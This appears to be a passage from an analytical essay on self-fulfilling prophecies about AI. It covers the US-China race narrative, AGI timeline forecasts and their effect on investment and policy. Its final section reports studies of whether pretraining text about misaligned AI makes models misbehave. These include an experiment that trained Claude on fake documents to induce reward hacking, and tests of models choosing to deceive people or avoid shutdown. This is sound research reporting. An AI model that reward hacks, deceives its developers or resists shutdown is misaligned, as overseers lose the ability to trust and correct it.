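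Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research. The forecasters expect a longer delay from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help build better ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. They predict that if Anthropic continued this while AI progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei has suggested requiring by law, would delay it by about two months.

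A delay of a few days shows that a leading company can hold back without waiting for its rivals, but it is too short to show whether they or China would follow.

Chinese officials and scientists have sent mixed signals since. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it didn't call for a slowdown. Days later, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". But on 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

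Lifland wants America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. America would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race whatever America did. America would lose some of its lead, but the plan would test the belief that China will race regardless.

### Three arguments about the race

The argument that the race story is false because it is harmful is an appeal to consequences. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story a "dangerous fiction", but his evidence that it is a fiction comes from Chinese policy, and its danger is a separate claim. The two claims are in tension over time, though, because the story will stop being a fiction if it fulfils itself.

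People who think the race can't be stopped can make the same mistake in reverse. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". The reasons he gives in that sentence are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. These are reasons a pause would be bad. They affect whether it is feasible only by influencing the people who would have to agree to it. If American leaders share his fear of an authoritarian lead, they are less likely to pause, so their fear is good evidence about what will happen. But it would be fallacious to conclude that a pause can't happen just because it would be terrible.

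**"The story causes racing, so a race is likelier."** This argument is sound if the story does cause racing, and a model by Roussel and colleagues helps show when it does. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the situation they call Preemption, a race is the only stable outcome, even if both states recognise that it will probably end in ruin, so a story about racing can do little to make one likelier. In the situation they call Trust, each state would rather pause if the other does, but fears being taken advantage of. The outcome then depends on what each expects of the other, as it did for a bank in the in-between range.

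They find Preemption most likely when rivals are closely matched, and Trust more likely as states come to fear losing control of AI. They think the room for a stable moratorium is limited now but growing. If so, the belief that a race is inevitable may currently do less to cause one than its critics suppose, but it could become decisive later.

If belief in an AI race sustains it, the race is not inevitable in the sense of happening whatever people believe. Let R(p) be the chance of a race when both governments assign it probability p. A race that is inevitable in this sense has R(p) close to 1 for every p, but if belief sustains the race, R(1) is high and R(0) is low.

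But the race might still have been inevitable if the belief was. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Perhaps two great powers that can't check each other's progress were always going to suspect the worst. The race would then depend on the belief, but nobody could have avoided either. So the argument also needs the premise that the belief could have been avoided.

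There is some evidence for this premise. American officials changed their minds about what the race was for from one administration to the next, and Chinese planners compared AI to electricity while some American planners compared it to the atomic bomb. Even so, a belief that could have been different in 2017 may be hard to change now. Merton thought a self-fulfilling prophecy ends only when people abandon the assumption that started it, but he warned that they can't do this simply by deciding to, and that telling them the truth is seldom enough.

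### Telling the story apart from the rivalry

Biggs's counterfactual test is hard to apply here because American talk of a race has often come with restrictions on China, and China might be reacting to either. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's "escalatory response" as a snowball effect, but a cut in the supply of chips gives China a reason to make its own, regardless of what it thinks about AGI.

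It would help to look at times when the talk and the restrictions did not change together. The October 2022 controls came a month before ChatGPT, and key officials became much more concerned about AGI after its release. An early Chinese push for home-made chips would therefore be better evidence of a response to the controls than to the AGI story. In July 2025 the talk increased while the White House loosened restrictions on chip sales. If Chinese officials then moved money towards AGI and cited American statements as their reason in internal documents, that would be strong evidence that the story influenced them. If they had already planned the spending, that would be evidence against such influence.

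Within America, researchers could brief randomly chosen legislative staff on an AI bill, include a paragraph about the race in only some of the briefings, and compare the staff's recommendations. This would measure how the race story affects its audience, which matters more than whether the speaker believes it. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. If so, Altman would have asked for the money even if someone had corrected his beliefs about China, but correcting the officials' beliefs might have made them less likely to provide it.

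## Public AI timelines: effects on investment, policy and AI models

Officials and investors also hear about AGI from forecasters, who often predict when it will arrive. If investors believe that AGI is three years away, they may pay for more chips and researchers, which would speed up its development and could make the forecast self-fulfilling. Legislators who believe the same forecast may pass safety laws or negotiate a pause, which would delay AGI and could make the forecast self-defeating.

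It isn't obvious which effect is larger. Investors can act within days and legislatures usually take years, but a pause could delay AGI by much more than any one group of investors could hasten it. Officials could also either delay or hasten AGI, since those who hear that it is near may want to regulate it or to get it before China does.

### How much could extra money matter?

Suppose AGI arrives when "effective investment", meaning yearly spending adjusted for how much progress each dollar buys, reaches a threshold K. Effective investment is I today and doubles every year, so it reaches K after log₂(K/I) years. Now suppose a published forecast raises it by a one-off 10%. The wait becomes

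log₂(K/(1.1 × I)) = log₂(K/I) − log₂(1.1),

and log₂(1.1) is 0.1375 years, or about 50 days. The answer is the same whether the threshold was two years away or twenty.

This assumes that investment stays 10% above its old path and keeps growing at the old rate. If investors only brought forward money they would have spent next year anyway, the gain would disappear. It also assumes that money is what limits progress. If power stations or chip factories are scarce instead, extra money may mostly raise their prices. And it leaves out anyone who responds by slowing down. A 50-day delay across the industry would cancel the effect.

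Fifty days is much smaller than the uncertainty in any AGI forecast, so an effect of this size gives little reason to doubt the forecast date. It could still be a reason not to publish, for someone who thinks every week of delay matters. In this simple model, a forecast that raised effective investment by about half a per cent would undo the two to three days that forecasters expect Anthropic's pretraining delay to gain.

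### An essay and a hedge fund

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency to argue that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and he expected automated researchers to produce superintelligence soon afterwards. As Transformer recounts, he also warned that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognise the importance of AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. That spending would also help to produce the AGI he was predicting.

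Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. It bought shares in companies that supply AI developers, such as Nebius and CoreWeave, and bet against software companies such as Adobe, using borrowed money to enlarge its bets. The fund amassed well over $20 billion in about two years, according to *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026). BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026), citing CNBC, gives a peak of about $45 billion.

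In July 2026 AI shares fell, the fund's banks demanded cash, and the fund sold most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, which implies it had more than quintupled its investors' money in the first half. In mid-November it managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

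Here a forecaster acted on his own forecast and persuaded clients to back him. Others may have followed, since Zuckerman and colleagues say that some people saw him as an AI oracle and that other investors tracked his fund closely. But much of this money did not directly pay for chips or researchers. When a fund buys shares from another investor, the company receives none of the money and gains only if a higher share price helps it sell new shares or borrow more cheaply. Investing directly in a start-up helps it more, but the fund provided only a small part of that money too. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, about sixteen times the estimated value of the fund's stake.

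Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors that many of the firm's predictions "came true", though he added that the firm had also learned how wrong it could be. Merton's warning about prophets who cite the course of events as proof that they were right applies to the first remark. A huge build-out followed the essays, but AI was improving quickly and companies had many other reasons to build. In the July crash, investors sold because of the cost of the build-out and higher interest rates, which shows how much investment depends on things other than the expected date of AGI.

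### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of how AI might become superhuman, with one ending in which AI companies race and another in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the story was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy. They also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures, and planned to give prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

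These aims can conflict. If the scenario alarmed people enough to slow AI down, its dates would turn out too early. The AI Futures Project, the group behind it, now makes its forecasts conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, so such a slowdown can't prove them wrong. But the condition doesn't cover investment that the forecasts attract, so the forecasters would still have to allow for that when choosing a self-consistent date.

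Which date people remember also matters. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note explaining that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Anyone who knew only the title would have acted on an earlier date than those medians.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Two months later Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.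 An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

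Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

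The forecasts may have contributed a little to the acceleration, if they drew money or talent to Anthropic. But the acceleration surprised the forecasters too, and it came after a year in which their median dates had been later than 2027. New evidence about AI has also moved their dates much further than publishing them plausibly could. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved by more than a year in three months, compared with 50 days in the investment example.

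### Who changed a decision because of a forecast?

Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. His answer shows how a warning about AI can become an argument about the race with China. The interview shows that the scenario reached a very senior official, but not that it changed anything he did.

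There is more direct testimony about an earlier forecaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In a February 2023 post, linked in the forum thread *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, had helped DeepMind to get funded, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he was well placed to know about that decision, though he may also have been teasing a critic. Yudkowsky's influence came more from arguing that AGI was possible and would matter enormously than from naming a year. But if Altman is right, Yudkowsky helped to start two of the companies that accelerated AI, even though he wanted to slow it down.

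Other cases look similar but have a simpler explanation. Transformer reports that ideas such as "short timelines" and "fast takeoffs" became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, and that the Biden administration based its chip strategy partly on them. Forecasters may have supplied the ideas, but the officials had also seen ChatGPT, and its abilities may have persuaded them.

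Anthropic's delay, announced twenty days after the AI Futures Project called for a pause or a slower pace, is another example. The forecasters may have persuaded the company, but the two could also have reacted separately to the same evidence, since METR's report was about Anthropic's own progress, which the company could see for itself. Showing that the forecast mattered would require something like a record of Anthropic changing its plans after 10 November for reasons taken from the forecast.

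### Should forecasters keep quiet?

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who wanted to slow AI down have accelerated it. He writes that by saying language models would soon change the world, they gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the models were critical to the nation's survival. He is referring to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and for drones that fire without a human in the loop. Marcus writes that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

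That "perhaps" is needed because Anthropic's models were already useful to the armed forces, which gave Hegseth a reason to want them without restrictions even if he thought AGI was decades away. And some of his colleagues rejected short timelines. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Krishnan's remark combines two complaints that need different evidence. If talk of imminent AGI is harmful, people have a reason not to spread it. Only "proven wrong" bears on whether AGI is imminent, and METR's later findings count against that claim. Marcus makes both complaints too, but he gives separate reasons for doubting the dates. In the summer of 2025 he said that timelines of two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test", and noted that language models were bad at telling the time, following the rules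 of chess and reasoning about causes. Those weaknesses are relevant to the date, but he was describing the models of mid-2025, and the acceleration since then is better evidence.

The forecasters reply that hiding a forecast would leave people unprepared. Lifland and colleagues published their November update quickly, accepting that it might contain modelling errors, because they thought it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development. They think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (make it reliably pursue the goals the companies intend), and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one.

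This reply is strongest when the AI companies already know what the forecaster knows. Anthropic didn't need the AI Futures Project to tell it how fast its research was going, so silence would mainly have left legislators and the public uninformed. The reply is weaker for forecasts that give investors new information, as Aschenbrenner's may have done in 2024. It also depends on the audience using the time well. Marcus fears that the people who take a warning most seriously will be the ones who want the technology for themselves.

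### Predictions that AI models read

Researchers can test how predictions about AI affect an AI model by training the same model with and without them, though they can't test how 2024 would have gone without Aschenbrenner's essays. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Then, in post-training, developers train it to behave as a helpful assistant. If the pretraining text is full of AIs that deceive their makers, the model may learn that AI assistants behave this way.

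In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that training a powerful model on a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. He proposed measuring the effect in existing models, comparing remedies on small models, and then having an AI company try the best remedies at scale. He told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

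Critics told the forecasters at AI Futures Project that scenarios like theirs might cause the misbehaviour they described. The project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that post-training matters much more than pretraining. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents about Claude "reward hacking", which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing it properly. Claude then reward hacked more often, but further training aimed at its behaviour removed nearly all of the effect. The article adds that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean", and that companies could filter their data if there was a problem.

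*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test that started from pretraining. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI from that text, along with stories about evil machines. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

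They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. They had written synthetic documents about situations similar to 2,671 of these scenarios, but none for the rest, so that they could test whether any effect extended to other situations. In one scenario, taken from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

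| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added predictions of bad behaviour raised the misaligned share by only six percentage points, from 45% to 51%, on the scenarios they covered, and had no effect on the others. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so either score may reflect near-random choices rather than a learned tendency to behave badly. The filtered model's lower score is better evidence that existing text about AI does harm. But the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including science fiction and ordinary discussion of AI, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of forecasts alone.

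Post-training reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. This counts against the forecasters' view that post-training would override the effects of earlier training. However, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added such documents only towards the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after post-training.

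These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The researchers trained each version only once, and training each several times would show how much of the difference is chance. They also left out the reinforcement learning on hard problems that leading companies now use, which the AI Futures Project expects to increasingly shape future models' values.

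A published forecast of 50,000 words is about 70,000 tokens. The added documents about misaligned AI came to about 5.5 billion tokens, nearly 80,000 times as much, and even they had only a small effect. So "a drop in the ocean" seems right for a single forecast, though copies and commentary would multiply it. The AI Futures Project mentions one exception. If a scenario proves eerily accurate, a future AI might identify with the AI in it rather than with the Terminator.

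If the effect is real, it makes predictions of misaligned AI slightly more likely to come true, so it would be odd to cite it as a reason to disbelieve them. A commenter on Turner's post worried that people would do something similar, using the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" to suggest that the real problem with AI is the people who worry about it.

The experiment gives AI developers more reason than forecasters to change what they do. Adding stories about well-behaved AI worked better than filtering, as the AI Futures Project had hoped it might, and lowered scores on tests of general ability by only two to four percentage points. Forecasters who are still worried can try to block the programs that collect training data from their websites without hiding the forecast from people. But they can't publish an AGI date for legislators without it reaching investors too.
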